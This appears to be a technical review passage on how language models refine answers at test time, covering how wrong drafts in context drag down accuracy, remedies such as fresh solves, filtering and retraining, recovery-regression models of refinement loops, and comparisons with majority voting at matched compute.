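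Feedback has more effect when it includes reasons. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model could see its own earlier answer and then received a note about the question. Adding reasons to a correct note raised the share of wrong answers the model fixed from 23.3% to 71.4%. Adding false reasons to a wrong note raised the share of correct answers it changed to wrong ones from 1.9% to 20.5%. A verifier that explains its verdicts therefore also does more harm when it is wrong.

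### When the model finds the error itself

For the second test, Cheng and colleagues went back to the runs with one unlabelled wrong draft and kept only those in which the model had called the draft incorrect. In these runs, Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 83.8% without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, compared with 51.9%.

Choosing runs this way favours the model. A model can find an error by working out the right answer, so a run with a correct verdict is more likely to end in a correct answer whatever effect the draft has. The filter also drops problems on which the model never rejected the draft. On MMLU-Redux it left Nemotron-32B with 293 of 569 problems, and the model's accuracy without a draft was 77.1% on those and 67.2% on the full set. Cheng and colleagues recalculated the baseline for the remaining problems, but that doesn't correct for the choice of runs.

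Nemotron's 93.3% is therefore weak evidence that reading and rejecting a wrong draft helps. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is more informative, because its score fell 23 points even though the selection should have raised it. But on the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B did as well after rejecting a draft as without one.

It is still unknown why Nemotron recovers and GPT-OSS-20B often doesn't. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning written by another model may help. But the two DeepSeek models in their study were trained this way, and both lost more than half their accuracy on AIME 2024 after reading one wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B may instead have trouble checking and solving in the same response, which would fit its large improvement when the prompt didn't ask for a check.

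Other experiments suggest that detecting an error and escaping its influence are separate abilities. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed DeepSeek models passages of reasoning about a different question. Most of the models recognised these as unhelpful when asked. But when the researchers inserted the same passages into the models' own reasoning, the models tended to continue them, and accuracy dropped sharply. When the inserted passages contained wrong reasoning about the right question, adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy considerably, but not to the level the models reached when solving the question from scratch.

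A model can also be better at correcting its errors than at detecting them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that an older Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% when it tried again. When the model was given its own guess at the error's location, it corrected only 12.8%. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that the confidence two open-weight models expressed helped predict which errors they would detect, but not which they could correct. The models' internal activations did predict which errors they could correct. How well a solver will do after a rejection therefore has to be measured separately from the verifier's accept rates.

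### Solving again without the draft

The remedy that uses the least compute is to leave the draft out of the context and solve the problem from scratch. This takes one new attempt and completely removes the draft's influence.

Even a small influence can matter in long tasks. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models a task of $T$ steps that fails if any step fails. If the chance of an error per step is $\varepsilon_0$ with a clean context and $\varepsilon_1$ with a failed attempt in it, the chances of success are

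$$(1-\varepsilon_0)^T \quad \text{and} \quad (1-\varepsilon_1)^T.$$

In a ten-step solution, raising the error rate per step from 5% to 10% lowers the chance of success from 60% to 35%. This calculation assumes that failed attempts in the context raise the error rate, and shows only how the increase would compound across steps.

Omitting a model's earlier replies from the context also helps in some conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models relied too heavily on their own earlier replies in about 14% of conversation turns. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites evidence that omitting those replies recovers much of the accuracy lost when a user reveals a task bit by bit.

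New attempts can also raise accuracy more than revisions do. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model revise four solutions, and they replaced each solution with a new attempt once it stopped changing. Revising the original four added at most 2.5 percentage points to accuracy, and the new attempts added 3 to 6.

Starting again helps only if the new attempt can differ from the old one. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that act step by step and always take the most probable token. Deleting a failed action restored the exact context that had produced it, so the model chose the same action again. Leaving the action in the context also encouraged repetition. The paper concludes that the context has to change after a failure, but without including the failed action. With random sampling, a new attempt can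 differ even if the context stays the same.

In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), giving agents a fresh context changed how they failed without making them succeed more often, though there were only 20 attempts per condition.

Discarding a draft can also lose useful work. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) examined attempts that had ended without a usable answer. When the model chose from a list of possible answers, keeping the draft produced a net 26 more correct answers, despite turning 13 correct answers into wrong ones. Many of those drafts were presumably unfinished rather than mistaken.

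A procedure can discard only the part of a solution that went wrong. Suppose a solution to the jacket problem (80 euros, down 25%, then up 25%) correctly reduces the price to 60 but takes a quarter of 60 to be 12. The procedure can delete everything after "60" and let the model continue from there. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. The model writes one step at a time and, if a check rejects the solution, identifies the first wrong step. The software deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues.

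Removing part of a wrong attempt from the context limits its harm only if the cut comes before the first error. *FoE* (2026) found that correcting a later mistake leaves the original one in the context, where it can cause new mistakes.

Samanta and colleagues' method raised accuracy by 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step solutions when the final answer was checked perfectly. Solving each problem repeatedly from scratch would also raise accuracy with a perfect check, so this gain alone doesn't show that keeping the early steps helped. When the model checked its own answers, the gain was smaller but still positive on balance.

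### Rewriting or filtering the draft

A procedure can clean up a draft, rather than delete it, before the solver reads it. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, the model rewrites the draft to fix its mistakes, then solves the problem with the rewritten version in the context. In the second, the model uses the problem alone to write a plan that contains no calculations or answer. It then keeps only the draft steps that look correct and fit the plan, and solves the problem with those steps in the context.

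The plan for the jacket problem might be to find the reduced price and then add a quarter of *that* price. If a draft subtracts 20 euros and then adds 20 back, the filter should keep the first step and drop the second.

Neither method asks the model to check the draft in the final call. The fair comparison is therefore with a wrong draft and no instruction to check it:

| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check | Wrong draft, not told to check | Rewritten | Filtered |
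|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4% | 65.5% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 47.0% | 16.9% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 57.6% | 34.2% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Redux | 70.6% | 40.5% | 23.9% | 30.2% | 39.1% |

For GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT 2025, more than half of the apparent 42-point gain from rewriting comes from dropping the instruction to check. Rewriting itself adds 20 points, and filtering adds fewer than 4.

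Rewriting did much worse on the multiple-choice questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute its failures to contextual drag during the rewriting, since the model has to read the wrong draft to fix it. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) found something similar when agents wrote accounts of their failed attempts at a visual puzzle. The agents blamed the execution or missing observations in all 24 accounts, continued the failed plan in 15, and proposed a different plan in none. Rewriting or summarizing an attempt can therefore remove its visible mistakes but keep the idea that caused them.

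Filtering was more reliable, probably because the draft can't influence the plan, though the model still has to judge which steps are correct. Qwen3-32B recovered fully on GPQA with one wrong draft but scored only 31.7% after filtering two.

Both methods also need more computation than a fresh solve, since rewriting takes two calls and filtering takes three. GPT-OSS-20B's 62.2% after rewriting is only 12 more correct attempts out of 336 than with no draft, and the rewriting call is itself another attempt at the problem. The evidence for filtering is stronger with Nemotron-32B, which scored almost 12 points higher with filtering than with a fresh solve on HMMT 2025. Even this gain should be compared with the result of spending the same computation on several fresh solves.

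### Training a model to restart

The most resource-intensive remedy is to retrain the model. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with a correct draft and half with a wrong one. Each example began with a check that correctly judged the draft. The example then reused the draft's answer if the draft was correct, and otherwise continued with a solution that GPT-OSS-20B had written without seeing any draft. The model was learning to reject a wrong draft and then reason as if it had never read it.

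| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong draft, before training | 17.5% | 18.8% | 13.3% | 21.2% |
| Wrong draft, after training | 40.6% | 20.7% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Correct draft, before training | 73.1% | 73.6% | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| Correct draft, after training | 50.6% | 49.0% | 44.9% | 49.1% |
| No draft, before training | 51.9% | 51.9% | 40.2% | 58.6% |

The model became better at resisting wrong drafts, mostly on AIME 2024, but much worse at using correct ones. This is surprising because half the examples taught it to reuse correct drafts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may have become too cautious, or that it puts too much effort into checking.

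Whether training helps overall depends on how many of the drafts are correct. On AIME 2024, training gains 23.1 points when the draft is wrong and loses 22.5 when it is correct, so it helps if fewer than about half of the drafts are correct. On the other three sets, that cutoff is only 7–19%, depending on the set. On three of the four sets, the original model with no draft beats the trained model even when every draft is correct (last row of the table).

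Other forms of training have had mixed results. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the final answer, raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy after a wrong draft by 2 to 5 points. *Re²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to abandon an unpromising line of reasoning and start again. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) found that a model trained with wrong drafts of the same problem in its context learned to make small edits until the answer was right. Training with wrong drafts of other problems avoided this and led to longer reasoning.

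### Matching the remedy to the verifier

Whether to keep or discard a draft depends on $q$, the probability that it is correct. By the rule for admitting drafts, reading a single draft beats a fresh solve when $q$ is above $L/(G+L)$, where $L$ is again the loss from a wrong draft and $G$ the gain from a correct one. For the untrained GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, $L$ is 34.4 points and $G$ is 21.2, so $q$ has to be above 62%. At that threshold, returning the draft gives 62% accuracy, while reading it gives 51.9%, the same as a fresh solve. Returning it is also more accurate at every higher $q$. The same is true on the other three sets, so with this model and prompt, reading a single draft is never the best option. A procedure should return the draft if it is likely enough to be correct, and otherwise solve the problem afresh. Reading could still be worthwhile if $L$ were smaller, and filtering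 the draft or dropping the instruction to check it can sometimes reduce $L$ enough.

A verifier with true-accept rate $t$ and false-accept rate $f$ also rejects some correct drafts. If a share $p$ of all drafts is correct, the share of *rejected* drafts that are correct is

$$\frac{(1-t)\,p}{(1-t)\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $f = 0.2$, the probability that a rejected draft is correct is 11% for a verifier with $t = 0.9$ and 33% for one with $t = 0.6$. Suppose a more resistant model loses 3 points from reading a wrong draft and gains 10 from reading a correct one, so that reading helps on average when $q$ is above 23%. This model should discard the drafts that the first verifier rejects but read those that the second rejects, perhaps after filtering, because discarding them would lose too many correct drafts. GPT-OSS-20B should discard the rejected drafts in both cases.

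A remedy applied only after a rejection can't help with a false accept. At a false-accept rate of $f = 0.2$, a fifth of the wrong drafts stay in the context unchanged, however well the model restarts after rejecting the others. Accepted drafts can also be rewritten or filtered, but if the same model checks and cleans them, it may miss the same error twice.

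## Running several rounds of refinement

A round of refinement can fix a wrong solution or make a correct one wrong. More rounds create more chances for both, so the final accuracy depends on how often each happens.

### A simple model of the loop

The following example uses made-up rates. A procedure holds one solution to each of many problems, and in every round a verifier checks each solution. If the verifier accepts a solution, it stays unchanged. If not, the model reads it and writes a new one.

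The *recovery rate*, $r$, is the chance that a round turns a wrong answer right. The *regression rate*, $g$, is the chance that it turns a right answer wrong. If accuracy is $A$ before a round, then after it accuracy is

$$A' = A(1-g) + (1-A)\,r.$$

Accuracy stops changing when regressions and recoveries balance, so that $Ag = (1-A)r$. This happens at

$$A^* = \frac{r}{r+g}.$$

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to this limit by $1-r-g$.

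Both rates depend on the verifier, because only the solutions it rejects change. Let $t$ be the verifier's true-accept rate and $f$ its false-accept rate. Then $r$ is $(1-f)$ times the chance that refinement corrects a rejected wrong solution, and $g$ is $(1-t)$ times the chance that it makes a rejected right solution wrong.

Suppose $t$ is 0.9, the chance of fixing is 0.2 and the chance of spoiling is 0.3. Then $g$ is 0.03, and $r$ is 0.12 if $f = 0.4$ but only 0.04 if $f = 0.8$. Starting from 60%, accuracy develops like this:

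| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = 0.4$ | 60% | 63% | 71% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| $f = 0.8$ | 60% | 59.8% | 59.1% | 58.5% | 57.8% | 57% |

The second verifier accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones, which would be enough for filtering to help. The loop still lowers accuracy, because 60% is already above the loop's limit with this verifier. The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so the loop with the first verifier would raise a solver that starts below 80% but lower one that starts at 90% to 80%.

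Wrongly rejecting right solutions also matters more here than in selection. The odds of a right answer at the limit are

$$\frac{r}{g} = \frac{1-f}{1-t} \times \frac{\text{chance of fixing}}{\text{chance of spoiling}}.$$

With $f = 0.4$, the limit rises from 80% to 89% if the verifier rejects 5% of right solutions instead of 10%. Halving $f$ instead raises the limit only to 84%. Rejection sampling depends on $t/f$, so halving $f$ would help there far more than halving the share of right solutions rejected.

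*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same recurrence for each question separately. It assumes that the model reads only its latest answer, which keeps the two rates constant. If all earlier attempts stay in the context, the rates can change. In one test of a similar mathematical model, *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated ten turns of repeated answering on MathQA, a set of math questions. Simulated accuracy at the tenth turn differed from measured accuracy by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

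Average rates can be misleading when problems differ. Suppose $r$ is 0.24 on half the problems and 0 on the other half, while $g$ is 0.03 on both. The average recovery rate is still 0.12, but accuracy settles at 89% on the first half and 0% on the second, for an average of 44% instead of the 80% predicted from the average rates. Accuracy on the second half falls to zero slowly, since each round spoils only 3% of the remaining right answers. A forecast based on the first round will also tend to be too high, because the problems that are easiest to fix are soon corrected, and the measured recovery rate then falls even if it is constant for each problem.

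### When the same wrong solution passes every time

In the model, checks are independent, so with $f = 0.4$ a wrong solution would pass five in a row only about 1% of the time. But the experiments with repeated checks showed that real verifiers tend to repeat their verdicts on the same text.

In the extreme case, the verdict on a given solution never changes, so the loop never revises an accepted solution, whether right or wrong. With $f = 0.4$ and a starting accuracy of 60%, the first check accepts a wrong solution for 16% of all problems. More wrong solutions pass in later rounds, and accuracy settles at 67.5% instead of 80%.

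With $f = 0.8$, accuracy starts and ends at 60%. Most wrong solutions and most right ones are permanent, so the loop changes little. Real verifiers fall somewhere between the two cases. One way to find a verifier's position is to check the same solutions several times and count how often the verdict changes.

### Measured gains and losses over rounds

Before today's reasoning models, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that models refining their answers without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse.

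Cheng and colleagues saw a similar decline in GPT-OSS-20B, which does reason at length. The model attempted each problem once, then tried again in each later round with its previous solution in the context, whether right or wrong. Average accuracy over 16 such sequences fell gradually with each round. When the model instead wrote independent solutions and took a majority vote, accuracy rose steadily.

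The recovery-regression model predicts this decline. This loop has no separate verifier to protect a solution from revision, so $r$ is the model's accuracy after reading a wrong draft, and $g$ is its error rate after reading a correct one. Cheng and colleagues measured both in their separate tests with prepared drafts:

| GPT-OSS-20B | Accuracy without a draft | $r$ | $g$ | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
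| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 26.9% | 39% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 26.4% | 42% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 29.7% | 31% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 23.2% | 48% |

On all four sets, the predicted limit is 9 to 13 points below the accuracy of a first attempt. The exact limits are uncertain because the rates are averages over different problems and other models wrote many of the drafts. But one round is enough to measure the two numbers that determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

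A verifier could reverse the decline by leaving most right answers unchanged. With the AIME 2024 rates and a verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$, predicted accuracy approaches about 80% if every check is an independent draw and 60% if verdicts never change. Both are above the 51.9% accuracy of a first attempt.

Other models gain from repeated revision even without a separate verifier. Madaan and colleagues had o3-mini revise one solution over several rounds, and compared this with a single long attempt that used the same number of tokens in sequence. Revision scored 81.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 76.9% for the single attempt, and 77.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 73.5%. With a larger budget per round, however, o3-mini scored only 73.1% on AIME 2025. When it analyzed the errors in its draft before revising, it scored 77.9%. The same analysis changed Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores by about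 a point or less.

Madaan and colleagues also ran a much longer loop with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The model scored 88.8% on AIME 2024 with at most six rounds and 90.4% with 17. That gain is about half a problem on a 30-problem test, as one would expect if accuracy was already near its limit.

### Refining several solutions and then voting

Refinement that spoils one solution does less damage if the procedure votes over several. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had small open-weight models write eight solutions to each problem and refine each one separately for four rounds. In each round, the model continued or rewrote the solution, criticised the result and corrected it. A majority vote over the eight refined solutions decided the final answer.

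They counted a recovery when the majority answer changed from wrong to right, and a regression when it changed from right to wrong. They reported both as shares of all questions, so the change in accuracy is recoveries minus regressions. Dividing the recoveries by the share of questions that were wrong before the round gives $r$. For example, if accuracy is 60% before the round and 4.8% of all questions recover, $r$ is 4.8/40, or 12%.

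Recoveries continued through the rounds while regressions stayed limited. For some models and rounds, though, the correction step made more correct individual solutions wrong than it fixed, even as the vote improved. Isolated errors don't change the result of a vote as long as the right answer still has the most support.

In one example, a geometry problem whose answer is 28 degrees, one of the eight solutions had the right answer after the second and third rounds but a wrong one after the fourth. Five others still ended at 28, so the vote was right. For one of those five, the critique contained an objection to the reasoning and an equation that would make the angle negative. The correction step didn't use that equation and produced a better argument for 28, which was already the solution's answer. Counting changed answers therefore misses some changes in the reasoning, and a revision can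 be useful even when the criticism that prompted it isn't valid.

The gains were largest for the weakest model. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% by voting on its original solutions and 58.0% after refinement. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 79.0% to 81.6%. But the small model still reached 55.6% when the researchers removed only the critique from the loop, so finding errors explains little of its improvement. Refinement also uses 104 model calls per problem, compared with eight for voting, and the study didn't test voting with equal computation.

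More rounds didn't consistently help. With eight solutions per problem, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% on the AMC 2023 competition with two rounds, 35.0% with three, 42.5% with four and 40.0% with five. If the rates were constant, accuracy would move steadily towards its limit. But each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so much of this variation could be chance.

### Why the same start can lead to different results

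Recovery rates can differ even between problems with the same starting accuracy. Of the four hard AIME 2024 problems that Madaan and colleagues traced with Gemini-2.5-Flash, two had the same number of correct first-round drafts, but only one improved with more drafts and rounds. In the simple model, too, the starting accuracy doesn't determine the limit. The final scores don't show whether the procedure failed to pass on the other problem's correct drafts or the model failed to use them.

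A third problem, which had no correct first-round drafts, went from one success in 16 runs to none. Madaan and colleagues suggest "summary drift" as the cause, in which a summary overemphasizes a wrong idea and later rounds reinforce it. This could happen, but a difference of one run is very weak evidence for it.

### How one error leads to others

*FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors") found that a revision can correct a later mistake but leave its cause in place. The study examined single responses from reasoning models, which often contain several complete solutions. A language model identified the errors in each response and judged which earlier error, if any, had led to each later one. These links form trees, and an error with no earlier cause is the root of a tree.

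On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions contained an average of 6.9 trees of errors with 7.1 errors each, and its later solutions contained 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors each. The trees depend on a language model's judgement of which errors caused others, but the researchers also tested the effect directly by correcting selected errors. Correcting the error at the root of a tree slowed the growth of errors, even after it had led to others.

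The researchers also told Qwen3-8B, through inserted prompts, that there was an error. In its first solution, it made a real correction 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, 64.2% of its responses were "fake corrections", which changed the wording but kept the wrong reasoning, and another 31.1% didn't correct the error. That leaves about 5% for real corrections.

Later solutions also replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse, for all five models tested on both AIME 2025 and GPQA. *FoE* reports that 75–83% of wrong first solutions stayed wrong, but the denominator also includes cases where the first solution was right and a later one was wrong. The published figures imply that 92–99% of wrong first solutions stayed wrong. The share of right first solutions that were followed by wrong ones can't be calculated, because the table leaves out cases where both solutions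 were right.

### Small errors in a step-by-step verifier

Checking a solution while the model writes it could catch an error before later steps build on it. A *step-level verifier* (also called a process verifier) scores an unfinished solution by how likely it is to become an acceptable one. The generation procedure then uses these scores and the model's probabilities to choose each next piece of text. With perfect scores, this produces acceptable solutions far more efficiently than writing complete solutions and rejecting the bad ones.

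*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors in the scores can add up. In one example, a model writes a string of letters, choosing *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and any string without a *c* is acceptable. A perfect verifier would make the model choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier instead overrates every string ending in *a* by 10%, the model chooses *a* with probability $1.1/2.1$, or 52.4%.

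Over 100 letters, this adds about two extra a's, well within normal random variation. Over 10,000 letters, it adds 238, nearly five times the usual random variation, so almost none of the strings look like typical correct samples. In general, for an overrating of $\varepsilon$ and a string of length $H$, the distance from the correct distribution grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it is close to its maximum. Every string in this example is still acceptable, and only the mix of outputs is wrong. In a reasoning task, a similar bias could favour a line of argument that leads to a wrong answer.

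A remedy called VGB lets the procedure delete text as well as add it. At each step, it randomly chooses between adding the next piece and removing the last one, with probabilities based on the model and the verifier. If the verifier overrates an unfinished solution, the procedure enters it too often but also backs out of it too often. These effects cancel in the long run, so finished solutions appear with the correct probabilities even though the intermediate scores are wrong.

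This guarantee depends on the scores of finished solutions being correct. Backtracking can make up for errors in the intermediate scores, but not for a final check that accepts a wrong solution. In experiments, VGB outperformed simpler sampling on several measures when generating balanced brackets and Python test cases. Neither task shows how much VGB would improve accuracy in mathematical reasoning.

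### Why the first wrong step matters

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyzes how many attempts a model needs when its context includes its failed attempts and notes on where they went wrong. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. An independent attempt succeeds with probability $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08%, so the model needs about 1,250 attempts on average. If it could always find its first wrong step and restart just before it, it would need about ten.

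Wolf and colleagues prove a version of this that doesn't require perfect detection. Each time the model marks a step as wrong, that step becomes less likely in later attempts. If the model finds the *first* wrong step often enough, the number of attempts grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. Without information about where the first error is, it can grow exponentially. The difference arises because ruling out an early step also rules out every solution that continues from it, rather than just one complete solution.

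Detecting errors late removes the advantage. Suppose the model notices only errors in the second half of a solution until it has ruled them all out. For a solution with $n$ steps, Wolf and colleagues show that the chance of a correct *first* step then doesn't improve for about $2^{n/2}$ attempts, which is about a million when $n = 40$. Encouraging a wrong step because it looks right is worse, since it directly lowers the chance of success.

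False alarms do less harm in this theory. If the model marks each correct step as wrong at most $d$ times, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to $d$. Rejecting right solutions can be very harmful in the recovery-regression model, but Wolf and colleagues assume that the search ends as soon as the model writes a correct solution, so no later attempt can spoil it. Their result is therefore about coverage. Without a reliable final check, the procedure could continue past that solution or stop at a wrong one.

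The theory also assumes that the model never restarts from a point it has already marked as wrong, but Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes return to such points repeatedly, and that this accounts for many of their failures. In short arithmetic and equation-solving tasks with one inserted error, Qwen3-4B-Instruct sometimes found the exact step and sometimes noticed the problem only later. Finding the first conceptual error in a competition problem could be much harder.

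### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule runs the same number of rounds on every problem. In the first example, with a limit of 80%, the first five rounds produce just over half of the possible gain, and reaching 90% of it takes 15 rounds. In the second example, the best number of rounds is zero. One labelled round is enough to see whether recoveries outnumber regressions at the start. Choosing a larger number of rounds requires measuring each one, because the recovery rate can fall.

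A procedure can also stop working on a problem once the verifier accepts a solution. This protects correct solutions once they are accepted and saves computation, but it makes every false accept final. In the first example, accuracy ends at 67.5%, the same as when verdicts never change. Rechecking accepted solutions in later rounds can raise this towards 80% only if the new verdicts are at least partly independent of the old ones.

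Another signal is how confident the model was while writing. In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) use a small neural network to decide after each solution whether to stop, re-examine the reasoning or try a different approach. Its only input is how strongly the model favoured particular tokens, averaged within each of 16 consecutive parts of the text. Correct solutions tended to have higher confidence near the end, while wrong ones often started with slightly higher confidence.

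The method, CoRefine, took an average of 2.7 rounds per problem. Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over 20 solutions, using three models and four competitions. CoRefine was more accurate in five of the 12 combinations, less accurate in five and equally accurate in two. It used 32–95% fewer tokens, so its main benefit was lower computation.

A branching version starts with several solutions and stops when enough of them look finished. On 94 of 120 problems, at least half of the network's decisions were to stop, and the final answer was right on 92.6% of those problems. The figure was 100% for AIME 2024 but 80% for the harder HMMT 2025. These numbers may be optimistic, because the 120 problems are the complete sets from four competitions and the network was trained on 30% of them. In this run, accuracy on HMMT 2025 can't have been above 73%, although the main comparison reports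 82.7% for the same method and model.

*FoE* is stricter and tries to stop a reasoning model after its first solution. Its method, RED, raised accuracy by up to 19.0% and used 38–70% fewer tokens. RED also intervenes during the first solution where an error seems likely, so the improvement doesn't come only from stopping early.

If CoRefine reaches its maximum number of rounds, it returns the last answer, which may be wrong even if an earlier one was right. It could instead keep the best solution so far and replace it only when the verifier rates a new one clearly higher. Suppose, in the first example, that comparing the old and new solutions picks the right one 80% of the time when exactly one is right. Recoveries then fall by a fifth, but regressions fall by four fifths, so the limit rises from 80% to 94%. With $f = 0.8$, it rises from 57% to 84%. Both results again assume that each round's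 errors are independent, whereas a verifier that consistently overrates one wrong solution would keep it indefinitely.

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on AI agents that handle customer-service requests and use apps. GPT-5.5 wrote its own evaluation criteria without seeing any correct results. If an attempt failed these criteria, the agent tried once more with feedback. The second attempt replaced the first if it passed or scored higher by a set margin (0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the first set of runs).

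The criteria were so strict that they passed only 6% of the airline tasks, although 66% succeeded, and so rejected most of the correct attempts. A loop that always kept the latest attempt would have risked replacing many of these with wrong ones. With the keep-best rule, the second attempt raised success from 62.0% to 66.0% on airline tasks, from 81.6% to 83.3% on retail, and from 70.2% to 76.3% on telecom. On the standard set of app tasks, success fell from 90.5% to 89.9%, a loss of one task.

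The rule also discarded some successful second attempts. Choosing the better attempt every time would have raised the success rate by another 2.4 to 12 points, depending on the task set. Asgari and colleagues adjusted the criteria using ten labelled tasks per set and ran the procedure five times. The agent then retried only 20–39% of tasks, gained 1.0 to 4.6 points over its first attempts, and lost fewer than one task per run on average.

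## Testing whether the procedure beats simpler uses of the same compute

A procedure that draws, checks and refines candidate solutions generates many times as much text as a single attempt, and generating more text often raises accuracy by itself. The procedure could therefore beat a single attempt even if the checks and revisions contributed nothing. Testing whether they helped requires comparing the procedure with simpler methods that use the same model on the same problems.

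### What to compare with

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One attempt | Does the procedure help at all? |
| One longer attempt | Would the model do as well with more room to reason? |
| Majority voting over as many attempts as the compute allows | Do checks and revisions add more than extra attempts would? |
| A fresh solve | Do earlier drafts help the attempt that reads them? |
| A perfect selector | How much could better selection still gain? |

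*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) shows why the comparison should include a longer single attempt. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt, Qwen3-4B solved 59.0% of MATH-500. Accuracy rose to 76.3% when the model also checked and repaired its answer wherever a small classifier predicted that this would help. But many of the short attempts had reached the token limit before finishing. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and no verification, the model scored 76.0% and used 28% fewer tokens in total than it did with verification.

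Voting is usually the harder baseline to beat. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including self-criticism, best-of-N and debate (in which copies of a model read each other's solutions and revise their own). He drew 16 attempts per question and repeatedly took votes over random subsets of them to measure voting's accuracy for every number of attempts from one to 16. He then compared each method with voting at the number of tokens the method generated. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting, and in ten the method was reliably worse. Only two of those ten results remained significant after correcting for the 36 comparisons, but the method was less accurate than voting in all 18 comparisons where the model had to choose among its own answers or rewrite them.

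For best-of-N, Mirzaei also compared two ways of choosing from the same eight solutions: letting the model pick one, or taking a vote in which the most common answer won. Picking scored 8.0 and 11.3 points lower than voting for the smallest model on the two benchmarks, and 2.0 and 1.3 points lower for the largest, differences too small to distinguish from zero. The gap shrank because the larger model's pick agreed with the vote more often. When they disagreed and one was correct, the vote was still usually the correct one.

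A method can beat one baseline but not another. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that debate was more accurate than one longer attempt with the same number of generated tokens, but no more accurate than voting. If the paper had compared debate only with the longer attempt, the gain would have seemed to come from the debate itself, when it came mainly from the vote at the end.

For newer models, the value of a judge depends on the other selection methods available. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues had five inexpensive models write three candidates per problem and then choose among them. On 292 sets of mathematics candidates, the models' choices were right 186 times and a vote was right 182 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Leaving out the judge cut the cost by 12–21%. On programming problems, which come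 with a few public example tests, picking the program that passed the most tests gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, while the models' own choices gave 376.

Some exceptions favour refinement. *CoRefine* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 11.7 points higher on HMMT 2025 with refinement than with a vote among 20 solutions, using nearly the same number of tokens. However, the network that guided the refinement had trained on some of the test problems.

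A fresh solve matters when the procedure puts drafts in the context, as Farmanfarmaian's all-wrong sets showed.

The perfect selector needs the known answers, so it is an upper limit on accuracy rather than a competing method. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) points out that if coverage is only slightly above the current accuracy, even a much better selector can improve accuracy only slightly.

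### Matching total tokens and waiting time

Suppose a model writes eight solutions of 5,000 tokens each. If it writes them in parallel, the user waits for about 5,000 tokens. If it writes each one as a revision of the last, the user waits for all 40,000. The provider pays for 40,000 tokens in both cases.

An evaluator has to match compute on two measures. *Total tokens* include every call, even those whose output the procedure discards, and approximate the compute used. *Tokens on the longest path* include only the longest chain of calls that must run one after another, and approximate waiting time. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) calls this second measure token latency and reports that it tracks real time well when the work runs in parallel. Both measures are needed because total tokens don't reflect the time saved by running calls in parallel, and the longest path leaves out the extra drafts that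 parallel methods generate.

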